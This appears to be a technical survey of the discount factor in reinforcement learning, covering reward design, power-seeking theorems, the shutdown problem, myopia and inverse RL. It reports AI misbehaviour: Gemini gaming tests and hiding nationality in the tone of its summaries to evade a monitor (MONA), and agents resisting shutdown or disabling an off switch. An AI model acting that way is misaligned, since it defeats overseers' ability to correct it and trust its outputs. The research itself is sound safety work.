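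| Model | Tasks | Turns, γ = 1 | Turns, γ = 0.95 | Success, γ = 1 | Success, γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | Easy | 18.4 | 15.5 | 93.3% | 92.6% |
| 4B | Medium | 23.9 | 20.2 | 73.8% | 69.0% |
| 4B | Hard | 33.7 | 29.3 | 20.2% | 17.9% |
| 9B | Easy | 16.4 | 14.0 | 95.2% | 88.6% |
| 9B | Medium | 21.5 | 18.0 | 78.7% | 64.8% |
| 9B | Hard | 31.2 | 24.1 | 19.4% | 9.8% |

The 9B model lost almost 14 points on medium tasks and about half of its successes on hard ones. Ma and colleagues describe the easy tasks as almost unaffected. That fits the 4B model, but the 9B model lost 6.6 points on them. The hard tasks take over 30 turns at γ = 1, and the effective horizon at γ = 0.95 is only 20.

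These figures come from three training runs per setting, and the discounted runs varied a lot, with standard deviations of 2.5, 5.7 and 7.4 points for the three sizes. The 3-point difference for the 4B model could easily be noise. The evidence of an effect is stronger for the larger models, partly because the mechanism is visible in the training data. In groups where every attempt at a task succeeded, the shortest attempt received the highest average credit 92% to 94% of the time at γ = 0.95, but only 5% to 16% of the time when credit for the same attempts was recomputed at γ = 1. In a further variant, the researchers discounted only these groups, where the attempts differ in length and timing but not in outcome. The two larger models still lost more than 4 points, while the 4B model lost nothing.

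Setting γ to 1 is safe here because every attempt stops after at most 50 turns, so the return stays finite. But it removes any incentive to finish in fewer turns, and turns take time and money. A designer who wants to account for this can subtract a fixed penalty per turn, chosen to match the time and money a turn really takes. Setting γ below 1 is a poor substitute because it shrinks future reward by a fixed proportion each turn, so it penalises an extra turn most when the agent is on course for a large success.

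### Rewards that suit one discount factor

Designers often respond to such behaviour by changing the reward until the agent acts as they want. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) found that 92% of the 24 experienced practitioners they surveyed had designed their latest reward function this way. The resulting reward may work only with the γ used during tuning.

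Booth and colleagues tested this in a small game where food lies in one corner of a grid and water in another. The agent can eat only when it is not thirsty, and it becomes thirsty with 10% probability at each step. Its score is the number of steps, out of 200, on which it is not hungry. A reward function for this game consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. They let each number take nine values from −1 to 1, dropped the reward functions that obviously reward the wrong thing, and trained agents on the remaining 5,196 at γ = 0.99, 0.8 and 0.5.

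They ranked the reward functions by the score agents accumulated during training with each discount factor, then compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. It was 0.07 between γ = 0.99 and 0.8, 0.04 between 0.99 and 0.5, and 0.12 between 0.8 and 0.5. One reward function gave 0.1 when the agent was neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 otherwise. In 1,000 further runs, its average score over all of training was between 87,000 and 102,000 at γ = 0.8, but between 5,000 and 20,000 at γ = 0.99.

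Much of this reshuffling may reflect how fast the agents learned rather than a change in the best policy, because the score covers the whole of training. The rankings were just as unrelated, with a τ of 0.11, when the researchers changed the learning rate, which controls how strongly each new experience alters the agent's estimates but does not affect which policy is optimal. The experiment shows that a designer needs to retest a reward function before using it with a new γ, but it does not separate the effect of learning speed from that of a change in the best policy.

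In a second part of the study, thirty people trained in reinforcement learning each had an hour to choose a reward function, an algorithm and its settings, including γ, for the same game. Booth and colleagues then computed the best policy for each person's reward and γ and compared its score with that of the intended policy. When food and water were in neighbouring corners, 83% of the submissions passed, compared with only 47% when they were in opposite corners.

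One expert participant assigned a reward of −0.05 for being both hungry and thirsty, 0.5 for having only one of these needs and 1 for having neither. With the corners far apart, the best policy was to stay hungry but not thirsty and collect 0.5 per step, which is another positive circuit. Most participants (83%) had chosen rewards by judging how good each situation was, and only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time. Such rewards suit an agent with γ = 0, but the participants gave them to algorithms that add up future rewards.

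Published reward functions have similar problems. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 19 papers that train cars by reinforcement learning and examined ten in detail. It compared a journey in which the car drives well until it crashes halfway with one in which the car never leaves its parking space. Nine of the ten papers gave enough information to compute both returns. In seven of those nine, the journey that ended in a crash had the higher return, because the rewards for progress before the crash outweighed the penalty for it.

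Knox and colleagues computed these returns without discounting, reasoning that a journey ends and so doesn't need it, although nearly all of the papers trained with discounting. The seven failures are therefore faults in the reward, not effects of γ. But discounting can add to them. Suppose a car earns 1 for each step of a tenth of a second and crashes after a minute. Without discounting, any crash penalty above 600 ranks the journey below staying parked. At γ = 0.99, the progress is worth about 100 at the start, while the penalty counts for only 0.24% of its size, so it would have to exceed 41,000 to have the same effect. This matters when the crash results from a much earlier decision, such as setting out on worn brakes. It matters less if the car can still avoid the crash in the last second, when the penalty counts almost in full.

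Readers could rarely have done such a calculation themselves, because only one of the ten papers fully described its reward, discount factor, end conditions and step length. Knox and colleagues had to request the missing details for the other nine.

### Lowering γ to help the learning

There are good reasons to train with a lower γ than the designer means. It usually makes learning more stable, and, as Jiang and colleagues showed, it can give better policies when an agent has little data. Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, explain the second effect as a form of regularisation, the general name for methods that keep a learned estimate from following the accidents of a small sample. They study temporal-difference methods, which move each value estimate towards a target. Let γₑ be the evaluation discount and γₗ a lower learning discount.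 Then the target is

r + γₗV(s′) = r + γₑV(s′) − (γₑ − γₗ)V(s′).

The lower discount factor thus subtracts a share of the estimated future value from every target and pulls the estimates towards zero, so an unreliable estimate of the distant future has less influence on what the agent does. For several methods of this type, Amit and colleagues prove that lowering γ is equivalent to leaving it unchanged and adding a penalty to the quantity the algorithm minimises. How well lowering γ works depends strongly on the amount of data, how the data are distributed and how quickly the process moves between states.

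The same subtraction also shrinks estimates that are correct. Suppose a robot can do maintenance now, which forgoes a reward of 1 but prevents a loss of 2 that would come fifty steps later. At γ = 0.99, preventing the loss is worth 1.21, so the best policy is to do the maintenance. At γ = 0.95, it is worth only 0.15, so the best policy is to skip it. The two policies are equally good at a γ of about 0.986. An engineer who trains at 0.95 to get through an early stage with little data has, in effect, removed maintenance from the robot's task. More data will reduce the errors that the low γ was supposed to control, but it will also make the robot skip maintenance more reliably.

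This change can happen without anyone deciding on it. Booth and colleagues point out that γ is formally part of the task but people usually select it to make the algorithm work. Default settings have the same effect. Ma and colleagues compared their method with GiGPO, another way of crediting individual turns, whose developers had adopted γ = 0.95 without testing alternatives. At that default, GiGPO completed 69.8% of the standard AppWorld tasks with the 9B model, compared with 72.8% for plain GRPO. At γ = 1, it completed 75.3%. With the 35B model, removing the discount raised GiGPO's completion rate from 57.0% to 74.4%, about level with GRPO. A reader who saw only the default results would have blamed the algorithm. According to Ma and colleagues, two papers from 2025, one by Liu and colleagues and one by Wang and Ammanabrolu, had already argued that γ below 1 is incompatible with this kind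 of group-based training over many turns.

Knox advises leaving the evaluation discount at 1 whenever a task has an end. The engineer can then lower the learning discount as far as it helps, provided they use the evaluation discount to choose among the trained policies. However, scoring policies over a long horizon takes long test runs, and the scores are uncertain when data are scarce. The engineer also has to revisit the learning discount as data accumulate.

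### Checks a designer can run

The easiest check is to convert γ into time. A reward falls to a tenth of its value after log(0.1)/log(γ) steps. For a car that acts every tenth of a second, Knox calculates that this takes 2.2 seconds at γ = 0.9, 23 seconds at 0.99 and just under four minutes at 0.999. With the usual 0.99, an event a minute ahead therefore has almost no influence. The step length matters as much as γ. One of the earlier human-reward systems that Knox and Stone reviewed also used 0.99, but with steps of 5 milliseconds, so a reward one second ahead kept only 13% of its value.

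The next check, which requires no training, is to rank a handful of possible trajectories by hand and compare that ranking with their returns. The trajectories should include the intended behaviour and the failures described above, such as circling near the goal, doing nothing, stopping before the work is complete and succeeding slowly. It helps to compute the returns with both the evaluation discount and the learning discount. If the ranking under the evaluation discount is wrong, the reward or that discount needs to change. If only the ranking under the learning discount is wrong, the learning discount has changed the task.

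A single reversed pair proves that there is a flaw but, as Knox and colleagues note, does not show how serious it is. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes a metric for how closely the preferences implied by a reward function match a person's preferences over distributions of trajectories. The paper warns that the result may be unreliable if the person's stated preferences do not reflect what they believe.

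Rankings of certain outcomes say nothing about risk, and for this Knox and colleagues use indifference points. Take a bad trajectory A, a safe one B and a good one C, with returns G(A) < G(B) < G(C), and find the probability p at which the gamble is worth as much as the safe option:

G(B) = p·G(C) + (1 − p)·G(A).

In Knox's teaching example a successful drive is worth 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. The ranking is right, but p is 5/6, so driving is better than staying parked as long as there are more than five successful trips for every crash. When Knox and colleagues applied the check to the nine published reward functions, none of them required a car to drive more safely than their rough estimate for a drunk driver aged 16 or 17. The strictest would have approved of a car that crashed 2,000 times as often. (One of the nine was for a racing game, to which road standards do not apply.)

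Discounting can raise or lower an indifference point. Suppose that in the teaching example the trip takes 200 steps and a crash would come at step 100. At γ = 0.99 the crash is discounted less than the arrival because it comes sooner, so the indifference point rises from 5 successful trips per crash to 13.7. Now suppose the car earns 1 for every step of a 600-step trip, and a crash halfway brings a penalty of 3,000. Without discounting, the indifference point is 4.5 successful trips per crash, but at γ = 0.99 it is only about 0.5, because the rewards for the first part of the drive arrive long before the penalty. A designer therefore has to compute the point for the reward in question, and can't assume that a lower γ makes an agent either more careful or more reckless.

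The last check is to train or plan with a range of discount factors and compare the results on one fixed score, such as the time to the goal or the share of tasks completed, because returns computed with different discount factors are not comparable. Recording the undiscounted sum of the reward also helps to explain a drop in task performance. If the sum rises while performance falls, as generally happened with increasing γ in Knox and Stone's experiments, this suggests that the agent is collecting reward in a way the designer did not foresee. If both fall, poor learning is the more likely cause.

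*Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for ρ-POMDPs* (Cooper and Velasquez, 2026) studies agents that can give up some reward to make observations before they commit to a decision, and that receive a reward for the information they gain. Discounting should make such an agent slightly more inclined to gather information early, because the reward for information arrives before the reward for the decision. The paper nevertheless reports robust performance at γ = 0.9, 0.95, 0.99 and 1. Performance could still drop at values between these four, and the result holds only for the tasks tested. Changing the task can reveal failures, as it did for nearly half of the reward functions that passed with food and water in neighbouring corners but failed when the water was moved.

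## Long horizons, power and short-sighted agents

An agent with a higher discount factor gains more from staying in operation and keeping its options open. This matters for safety because people who find an agent misbehaving will usually want to switch it off.

Suppose a robot stands at a fork. It can switch itself off, after which it stays off and receives 0.6 at every step. Or it can enter a hall that gives 0.3 per step. It can remain there, or go on to one of three rooms and stay for 0.2, 0.5 or 0.9 per step. Switching off is worth 0.6γ/(1 − γ), and the best route through the hall is worth 0.3γ + 0.9γ²/(1 − γ). Multiplying both by (1 − γ)/γ leaves

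switching off: 0.6

hall, then the best room: 0.3(1 − γ) + 0.9γ

The two tie at γ = 0.5. The robot switches itself off at γ = 0.1, where the hall comes to 0.36, and keeps running at γ = 0.9, where the hall comes to 0.84.

To test whether this is typical, we can draw all five rewards at random, each uniformly between 0 and 1. If the hall gives h and the best room gives m, entering the hall is worth h + γ · max(0, m − h) on the same scale. The reward for being off is below any given x between 0 and 1 with probability x, so the probability that the robot should keep running equals the average value of entering the hall, which is 0.5 + 0.3γ. With 98 rooms instead of three, it is 0.5 + 0.49γ.

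| γ | Chance that running is better, 3 rooms | With 98 rooms |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 53% | 55% |
| 0.5 | 65% | 75% |
| 0.9 | 77% | 94% |
| 0.99 | 80% | 99% |

At γ = 0 the rooms don't affect the robot's choice, because it considers only the next reward. But a low γ doesn't give it a reason to switch off. Even at γ = 0, it keeps running whenever the hall gives a higher reward than being off.

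### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, prove general results of this kind. They measure the power of a state by how well an agent can do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V\*(s) − R(s)],

where V\* is the optimal value and R(s) the reward for the state itself, which the agent can no longer influence. In the random version of the fork with three rooms, the hall has a POWER of 0.8 and the off state 0.5, whatever the value of γ. The discount factor does not change how much power the hall offers, only how much that power counts in the robot's decision.

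The theorems define "most" reward functions by considering every way of reassigning a reward function's rewards to different states. One action tends to be optimal over another if, for every reward function, at least as many of these reassignments favour the first action as favour the second. The same definition works for a probability distribution over reward functions.

One of the results holds for every γ from 0 to 1, but it needs a strict symmetry. The futures available after one action must include a copy of those available after the other, with the labels of certain pairs of states swapped. The agent must also have no other way into either set of states. The fork meets both conditions, since staying in the hall for ever is a copy of staying off for ever. If the robot first had to cross a corridor where it could not stop, the timing would differ and the futures would no longer match.

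The main theorem drops the requirement about timing, but Turner and colleagues prove it only for γ = 1, where the agent maximises its average reward. In that case, only the states where the agent can end up matter. If it can settle in at least three states, then for each of those states, most reward functions make it optimal to end up somewhere else. Shutdown is usually one such state, so the agent tends to avoid it. In Pac-Man, most reward functions would favour staying alive, even if they were unrelated to the game's score.

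The comparison of POWER also holds for γ just below 1, because POWER changes continuously with γ. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal policies for such γ tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. More POWER also does not always make an action more likely to be optimal. In one of their examples with uniformly random rewards, one action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and the alternative leads to a state with a POWER of 2/3, yet the first action is optimal only a third of the time.

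### From counting rewards to predicting agents

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that these theorems do little to show that AI systems would disempower humanity. Part of his case is that the theorems concern something other than disempowerment. An agent with high POWER is well placed to achieve its goals, but its goal may be to help people or save whales, and avoiding shutdown is very different from taking control of the world.

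He also shows how easily the count can change by replacing the off state with "Dreamland", a large set of connected states in which the agent does something harmless, such as counting sheep, and which it can never leave. By the same theorem, most reward functions then favour Dreamland. In the fork with three rooms and γ close to 1, sixteen such states would turn an 80% chance that the robot should keep running into an 80% chance that it should enter Dreamland. A sophisticated agent would plausibly treat all those states as one, in which case counting states is a poor guide to its behaviour.

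Thorstad's most damaging objection is that we can infer little about which reward function an agent will acquire in training from how many of the reassigned functions favour avoiding shutdown. Someone who helps an old lady across the street would rob her if the values he attaches to the two outcomes were swapped, but that does not mean he could easily have become a robber. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to choose a good reward function, but reply that it may still be hard to find one that does not encourage harmful power-seeking.

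Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar added training to the model in 2023. According to Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), they assume that training fixes an agent's behaviour only in the states it visited, and that all reward functions consistent with that behaviour are equally likely. The agent then reaches a new state where it can shut down or continue. If a reward function favours shutting down, swapping the reward of the off state with that of a state the agent can keep returning to gives a reward function for which shutting down is not optimal when γ is high enough. Each additional state of this kind gives another equally likely reward function that favours continuing.

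Thorstad rejects the assumption of equal likelihood because trained models generalise. A model that has learned not to steal garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino snake just because it has never met one. Without the assumption of equal likelihood, the theorem gives no probability that a trained agent will resist shutdown. A designer who knows the reward function does not need this probability, because they can add an off state to the model of the task and compute the values of γ at which the agent would avoid it, as with the fork.

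### Patience and the off switch

The philosopher Elliott Thornley takes a different approach in *The Shutdown Problem* (2024), starting from an agent's preferences. The agent can leave a shutdown button alone, make it less likely that someone presses it, or make it more likely. Five of his six assumptions are familiar conditions on rational choice:

- the agent's preference between two options does not depend on what else is available
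- its preferences are transitive
- it likes a higher chance of a better outcome
- it does not mind when probability shifts between outcomes it considers equally good
- it plans by predicting its own later choices and working backwards

The sixth is that it cares only about the consequences of manipulating the button, not about the manipulation itself. Thornley proves that such an agent will reliably try to prevent a press if it prefers what it expects to happen without one, and to cause a press if it prefers what it expects to happen after one. It leaves the button alone only if it has no preference either way.

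*The Shutdown Problem* contains two further theorems. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal study of how people can interrupt AI agents, describes the three theorems together as a trade-off. Patience and the ability to discriminate between options make an agent useful, but they can also strengthen its incentive to manipulate the button, even when doing so means giving up something else it values.

Under ordinary discounting, a more patient agent should give up more now to protect its future reward. Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 per step from the next step onwards unless someone presses a button now, and it can give up some immediate reward to reduce the chance of a press from 50% to 40%. It should give up at most 0.1γ/(1 − γ), which is 0.01 at γ = 0.1, 0.9 at γ = 0.9 and 9.9 at γ = 0.99.

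Thorstad objects mainly to applying the sixth assumption once a person has asked the agent to shut down. The request is evidence that continuing would do harm, and an agent that respects people's wishes will care whether it obeyed. Thornley argues that it would be hard to train an agent to dislike manipulating the shutdown button. Thorstad answers that nobody would need to train this dislike unless the agent were already inclined to ignore such requests.

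One proposal based on Thornley's work leaves the agent patient but makes it indifferent to how long it runs. Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained agents in small grid worlds to choose each available run length equally often and to collect as many coins as possible within whatever length they got. The drawback, Thorstad points out, is that an agent able to extend a run from two steps to five still takes the short run half the time, however many more coins the long one offers.

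### Training agents to be short-sighted

Another option is to make the agent fully short-sighted by setting γ = 0. *Open Problems with Myopia*, an online essay, considers this as a safeguard against deception. An agent that behaves well during training only so that it can pursue other aims later is giving up reward now for something it wants in the future, which a truly short-sighted agent would never do. The essay's test is whether the agent presses a button that gives it +1 in the current episode and −10 in the next, as a short-sighted agent should.

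However, training an agent on immediate rewards does not guarantee that it reasons in a short-sighted way. It might learn the goal "do not press the button", which it can pursue one step at a time without looking ahead. Even an agent that wants only immediate reward might refuse to press. If it assumes that agents in other episodes reason as it does, it expects 0 when they all refrain and 1 − 10 = −9 when they all press. It might also refuse if the penalty of 10 falls on every agent after step 1,000 and it does not know which step it has reached. It should then refrain if it thinks the chance that it is past step 1,000 is more than 10%.

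People can also select for foresight without meaning to. If engineers repeatedly copy the agents with the best results over many episodes, they favour agents that sacrifice reward in one episode to do better in the next. Krueger and colleagues found in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* that adding such an outer loop sometimes produced this behaviour, even though the inner training was short-sighted. Finally, the immediate reward may depend on a forecast. If a person rates each piece of code by how many users they expect it to attract, an agent can earn high ratings by learning to predict and plan for that growth.

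### One step at a time, with an overseer's foresight

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, use such forecasts on purpose. Their target is reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward through behaviour its designer would not want, and in particular hacks that need several steps. In each state s, their method trains the agent to choose the action a that maximises

rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a),

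where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is an overseer's judgement of how much the action improves future prospects. This is equivalent to γ = 0. The approval does the job that the optimal value V\* did when the reward was rewritten for an agent with γ = 0, but it includes only benefits that the overseer can foresee. An early step in a hack earns nothing extra unless the overseer thinks it is a good idea.

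The MONA paper compares MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments, using the same rewards for both methods. In one, a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. It earned reward for writing correct tests and for passing them. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivial tests that were easy to pass. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on a separate set of thorough tests. The model trained with MONA earned less measured reward but wrote better programs.

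In another environment, the same model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten text. The researchers had built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. Under ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summary, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. A monitor that penalised any mention of nationality did not catch this. With MONA, changing the nationality did not affect the decisions, and the model scored about as well as possible without that information. The monitor probably did not cause the hidden signals, because the model still left nationality out and encoded it in the tone when the researchers accidentally rewarded mentioning it.

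In the last environment, an agent in a grid had to push one box into a hole watched by a camera, which ended the episode when it detected the box going in. An agent that planned far enough ahead used one box to block the camera and then pushed both into the hole for twice the reward, but the fully short-sighted agent did not. When the approval was noisy, the agent had to plan more steps ahead to do the task well, but even with a lot of noise, some planning horizons gave good performance without the hack. As with the discount window, the agent fails at the task if the horizon is too short and hacks the reward if it is too long.

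Because MONA makes an agent short-sighted, the agent cannot discover a good long-term plan that its overseer fails to appreciate. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's "Move 37", which looked like a mistake to Go experts at first but turned out to be brilliant. MONA also does not prevent single-step hacks, such as writing a program that hard-codes the expected test answers, and the agent still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about its current action. The overseer's approval must not depend on observed results. When the researchers based it on how a fixed copy of the model decided the loan, the agent again learned to signal nationality. They did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025. Their language model experiments had only two steps per episode, so the tests do not show how well an overseer's foresight would work over long tasks.

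Farquhar and colleagues also describe a version that counts rewards in full for a set number of steps and ignores all later ones. A discount factor above 0 has no such cut-off. At γ = 0.95, a reward fifty steps away keeps about 8% of its value, so an agent would still give up 1 unit of reward now to disable its off switch if doing so gained it more than 13 units fifty steps later.

The discount factor also treats all gains with the same delay alike. In the earlier maintenance example, a robot gave up a reward of 1 to prevent a loss of 2 fifty steps later, which was worthwhile only if γ was above about 0.986. If disabling the off switch had the same immediate loss and delayed benefit, it would become worthwhile at the same γ. No single discount factor could then make the robot do its maintenance and leave the switch alone.

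## Learning goals from people whose discount factor is unknown

A designer who cannot write down a suitable reward can try to learn one from people. In inverse reinforcement learning, an observer watches what a person does and infers which rewards would explain it. A related method fits a reward to people's choices between two short clips of an agent's behavior or two answers from a language model. Both methods need a model of how rewards lead to choices, and the usual models contain a discount factor. The observer has to assume a value for the person's γ, and an error in that value carries over into the inferred reward.

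Suppose a person with γ = 0.97 values a large parcel at twice a small one, and can have the small one now or the large one 10 steps later. With the delay, the large parcel is worth 2 × 0.97¹⁰ ≈ 1.47 small ones, so the person waits. An observer who assumes γ = 0.9 concludes that a large parcel is worth at least 1/0.9¹⁰ ≈ 2.87 small ones, because a person with that γ wouldn't wait 10 steps for less. If an engineer gives an agent the ratio 2.87 and γ = 0.97, the agent will wait up to 34 extra steps for a large parcel, but the person would wait only up to 22.

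Giving the agent the observer's γ as well doesn't solve the problem. With a ratio of 2.87 and γ = 0.9, the agent copies the choice that the observer saw, but it refuses to wait 11 steps. More observations may not help either. Suppose the observer also sees the person turn down a large parcel that would take 30 extra steps:

| Assumed γ | Ratio implied by waiting 10 steps | Ratio implied by refusing to wait 30 |
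|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | at least 2.87 | at most 23.6 |
| 0.97 | at least 1.36 | at most 2.49 |
| 0.99 | at least 1.11 | at most 1.35 |

With a discount factor of either 0.9 or 0.99, the two choices together rule out the true ratio of 2. But they don't contradict each other, so the observer has no reason to suspect a mistake.

### Why a wrong γ leads to a wrong reward

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that an observer who assumes the wrong γ has no guarantee of learning a reward with the same optimal policies as the true one, except where actions make no difference to what happens next. The result holds for the three most common models of behaviour, all of which use γ to compute values. In the first, the person always takes a best action. In the second, Boltzmann rationality, the person takes better actions more often, with probabilities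 that grow exponentially with the value of the action. In the third, the person maximises discounted reward plus a bonus for varying their actions.

The reason is that many rewards explain the same behaviour. Give each state s an arbitrary number Φ(s), called its potential, and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. For an agent with discount factor γ, these additions cancel along any path, apart from the potential of the starting state, so the agent behaves as before. An observer who assumes γ₁ therefore cannot distinguish the original reward from one with γ₁Φ(s′) − Φ(s) added. But if the discount factor is really γ₂, we can write the addition as

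γ₁Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γ₂Φ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (γ₁ − γ₂)Φ(s′).

The part in brackets doesn't change the best policy, but the last term can, because it is an extra reward for reaching states with a high potential. A designer who rewrites a reward for another discount factor adds a term of this form on purpose, but here it appears by accident.

The theorem requires the inferred reward to have exactly the same optimal policies as the true one. A reward that leads to one wrong choice in a state the agent hardly ever visits fails this test, just like a reward that reverses the whole task. Skalse and Abate presume that a nearly correct γ would lead to similar policies, but leave the question to later work. The formula above supports this only if something limits the potentials. If a state has a potential of 10,000, an error of 0.001 in γ leaves an extra reward of 10. If the observer considers only rewards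 between −1 and 1 and assumes γ₁ = 0.99, two rewards that differ in this way cannot have potentials above 200. The same error then leaves at most 0.2 per step, which is still ten times the idle reward that kept the parcel robot on its dock.

The same extra term appears if the observer assumes the right γ during inference but an engineer later trains the agent with a different one. Under Boltzmann rationality, misjudging how randomly the person acts does less harm, because the observer still learns a reward that ranks all policies correctly.

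Skalse and Abate say that, as an exception, γ does not affect which policy is best when the reward is on a single transition. That is true if every action has only one possible outcome, because the agent should then take the shortest route, but it is not true in general. For example, if one route reaches the reward in one step with probability 0.5 and otherwise fails, and another takes ten steps and always succeeds, the risky route is better at γ = 0.9 and the safe one is better at γ = 0.97.

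### Rewards learned from preferences

When people compare clips, the usual assumption is that they tend to prefer the clip with the larger sum of rewards. If G₁ and G₂ are the discounted sums over two clips, the probability of preferring the first is

1/(1 + exp(G₂ − G₁)).

If each clip lasts only one step, the sum contains a single reward, multiplied by γ⁰ = 1, so the probability does not depend on γ. Such preferences therefore give no information about γ, however many are collected, and an engineer who uses the fitted reward in a task with many steps must get the discount factor from somewhere else. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) points out that the best-known systems at the time for fine-tuning language models on human preferences used one-step clips.

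Knox and colleagues propose a different model, in which people judge how far each action falls short of the best one. This shortfall, or regret, is V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a), where V\*(s) is the optimal value of state s and Q\*(s, a) is the value of taking action a and acting optimally afterwards. Suppose one clip shows a robot moving toward a large parcel and another shows it standing still. Both contain zero reward, so the usual model predicts no preference, but the regret model predicts that people prefer the first clip if fetching the parcel is the best plan. Regret depends on γ even in a one-step clip, because the values include future rewards. Given unlimited preferences that follow this model, an observer who doesn't know γ can still find a reward function and discount factor that together give the correct optimal policies.

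This works only if people can recognise good decisions, which is harder in unfamiliar tasks. In a delivery game, the regret model predicted people's choices better than the usual model did, on 1,812 preferences from 50 people. But the game had no discounting, so this experiment doesn't show how well the model works when γ is unknown.

Knox and colleagues suspect that it is best to fit the reward with the γ that people applied when they judged the clips, and then to train the agent with the same γ. This γ cannot be observed directly, and people do not typically discount by a constant factor. Knox and colleagues therefore advise scepticism about fixing γ at a value below 1 when fitting the reward, except perhaps for people trained to discount by a constant factor, as in some financial work. They call this guidance speculative. Training with the same γ is also hard when the training algorithm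 is unstable at that value.

### People who do not discount by a constant factor

Experiments in psychology and economics suggest that people discount hyperbolically, with a weight of 1/(1 + kt) on a reward t steps away, so that each further step of delay matters less than the one before. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) gives the example of a person who can buy a gym membership (reward −1), then exercise (−16), then enjoy the benefits (30). With k = 1, the plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the start, so buying the membership seems worthwhile. Once the person has bought it, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so they would rather go home, which is worth 0.

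An observer who assumes a constant discount factor and sees someone buy a gym membership but never use it must conclude that the person does not mind buying it or enjoys the purchase itself. It is also unclear what an agent serving this person should do. Someone who sticks to the original plan exercises, someone who reconsiders goes home, and someone who foresees the change of mind never buys the membership. Skalse and Abate build several models of behaviour for general discount functions. They show that when agents do not discount by a constant factor, their behaviour does not generally reveal enough about the rewards to identify the correct optimal policy, even if the observer has unlimited data and the right model. Most of the results concern tasks that always end.

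A constant factor may still be good enough for a particular purpose. In *When and Why Hyperbolic Discounting Matters for Reinforcement Learning Interventions*, Moore, Nofshin and colleagues (2025) study a program that reminds people of a distant goal, such as recovering through physical therapy, when they would otherwise choose a nearby distraction. A missed reminder does more harm than an unnecessary one, so Moore, Nofshin and colleagues look for a constant γ that discounts distant rewards at least as much as people do. One established choice is γ = exp(−k). For k = 0.1, this is about 0.905, which gives a reward 30 steps away a weight of 0.05, while the person gives it 0.25.

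If the program also assumes that reminders are fully effective, this value ensures that it never misses a necessary reminder, but it sends too many. Moore and colleagues derive a higher γ that keeps the guarantee with fewer unnecessary reminders. In simulations where the program also had to learn how the environment works, assuming constant discounting led to better reminders than assuming hyperbolic discounting, even though the simulated people discounted hyperbolically and the hyperbolic model predicted their values more accurately. The guarantee depends on knowing k, which researchers can estimate with a questionnaire, and on knowing which kind of mistake is worse. An observer who wants to learn a person's whole goal usually doesn't know in advance which mistakes will matter.

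### Two people with known discount factors

Several discount factors can make inference easier if different people have the same rewards but different degrees of patience. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, analyse people who maximise discounted reward plus λ times the entropy of their choices, where entropy measures how unpredictable the choices are. Such people take every action some of the time, and the frequencies show how strongly they prefer one action to another. Let π(a | s) be these frequencies and P(s′ | s, a) the transition probabilities. Then, for any function v that assigns a number to each state, the reward

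r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′),

with the sum taken over all next states s′, explains the behaviour perfectly and makes v(s) the optimal value of state s. A task with n states and k actions has nk rewards. The frequencies supply only n(k − 1) independent numbers, because they add up to 1 in each state, so n numbers remain free. If the observer makes v constant, the reward is just the logarithm of the frequency plus a constant, as though the person cared only about the next step. Cao and colleagues note that many methods tacitly make this assumption.

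Now suppose a second person has the same rewards in the same environment but a different discount factor. The observer has two equations for each state and action:

r(s, a) = λ log π₁(a | s) + v₁(s) − γ₁ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v₁(s′)

r(s, a) = λ log π₂(a | s) + v₂(s) − γ₂ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v₂(s′)

If the observer knows λ, the transition probabilities and both discount factors, the only unknowns on the right are v₁ and v₂. Setting the two expressions equal gives nk linear equations for these 2n numbers. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the exact condition under which the equations determine the reward up to a constant. Each action has a table of transition probabilities. When the differences between the first action's table and each of the others are stacked, the resulting table must have rank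 n − 1. This means that for every non-constant function of the state, there must be some state where the choice of action affects the function's expected value one step later.

To see why this is enough, take two solutions and let u₁ and u₂ be the differences between their values of v₁ and v₂. Subtracting the equations gives, for every state and action,

u₁(s) − u₂(s) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) [γ₁u₁(s′) − γ₂u₂(s′)].

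The left side does not depend on the action, so the right side cannot either. By the rank condition, γ₁u₁ − γ₂u₂ is then a constant c, so u₁ − u₂ also equals c. Combining the two equations gives u₁ = c(1 − γ₂)/(γ₁ − γ₂) in every state. The rewards from the two solutions therefore differ only by a constant. Solving for u₁ requires γ₁ and γ₂ to differ, so a second person who is exactly as patient as the first adds no information about the reward.

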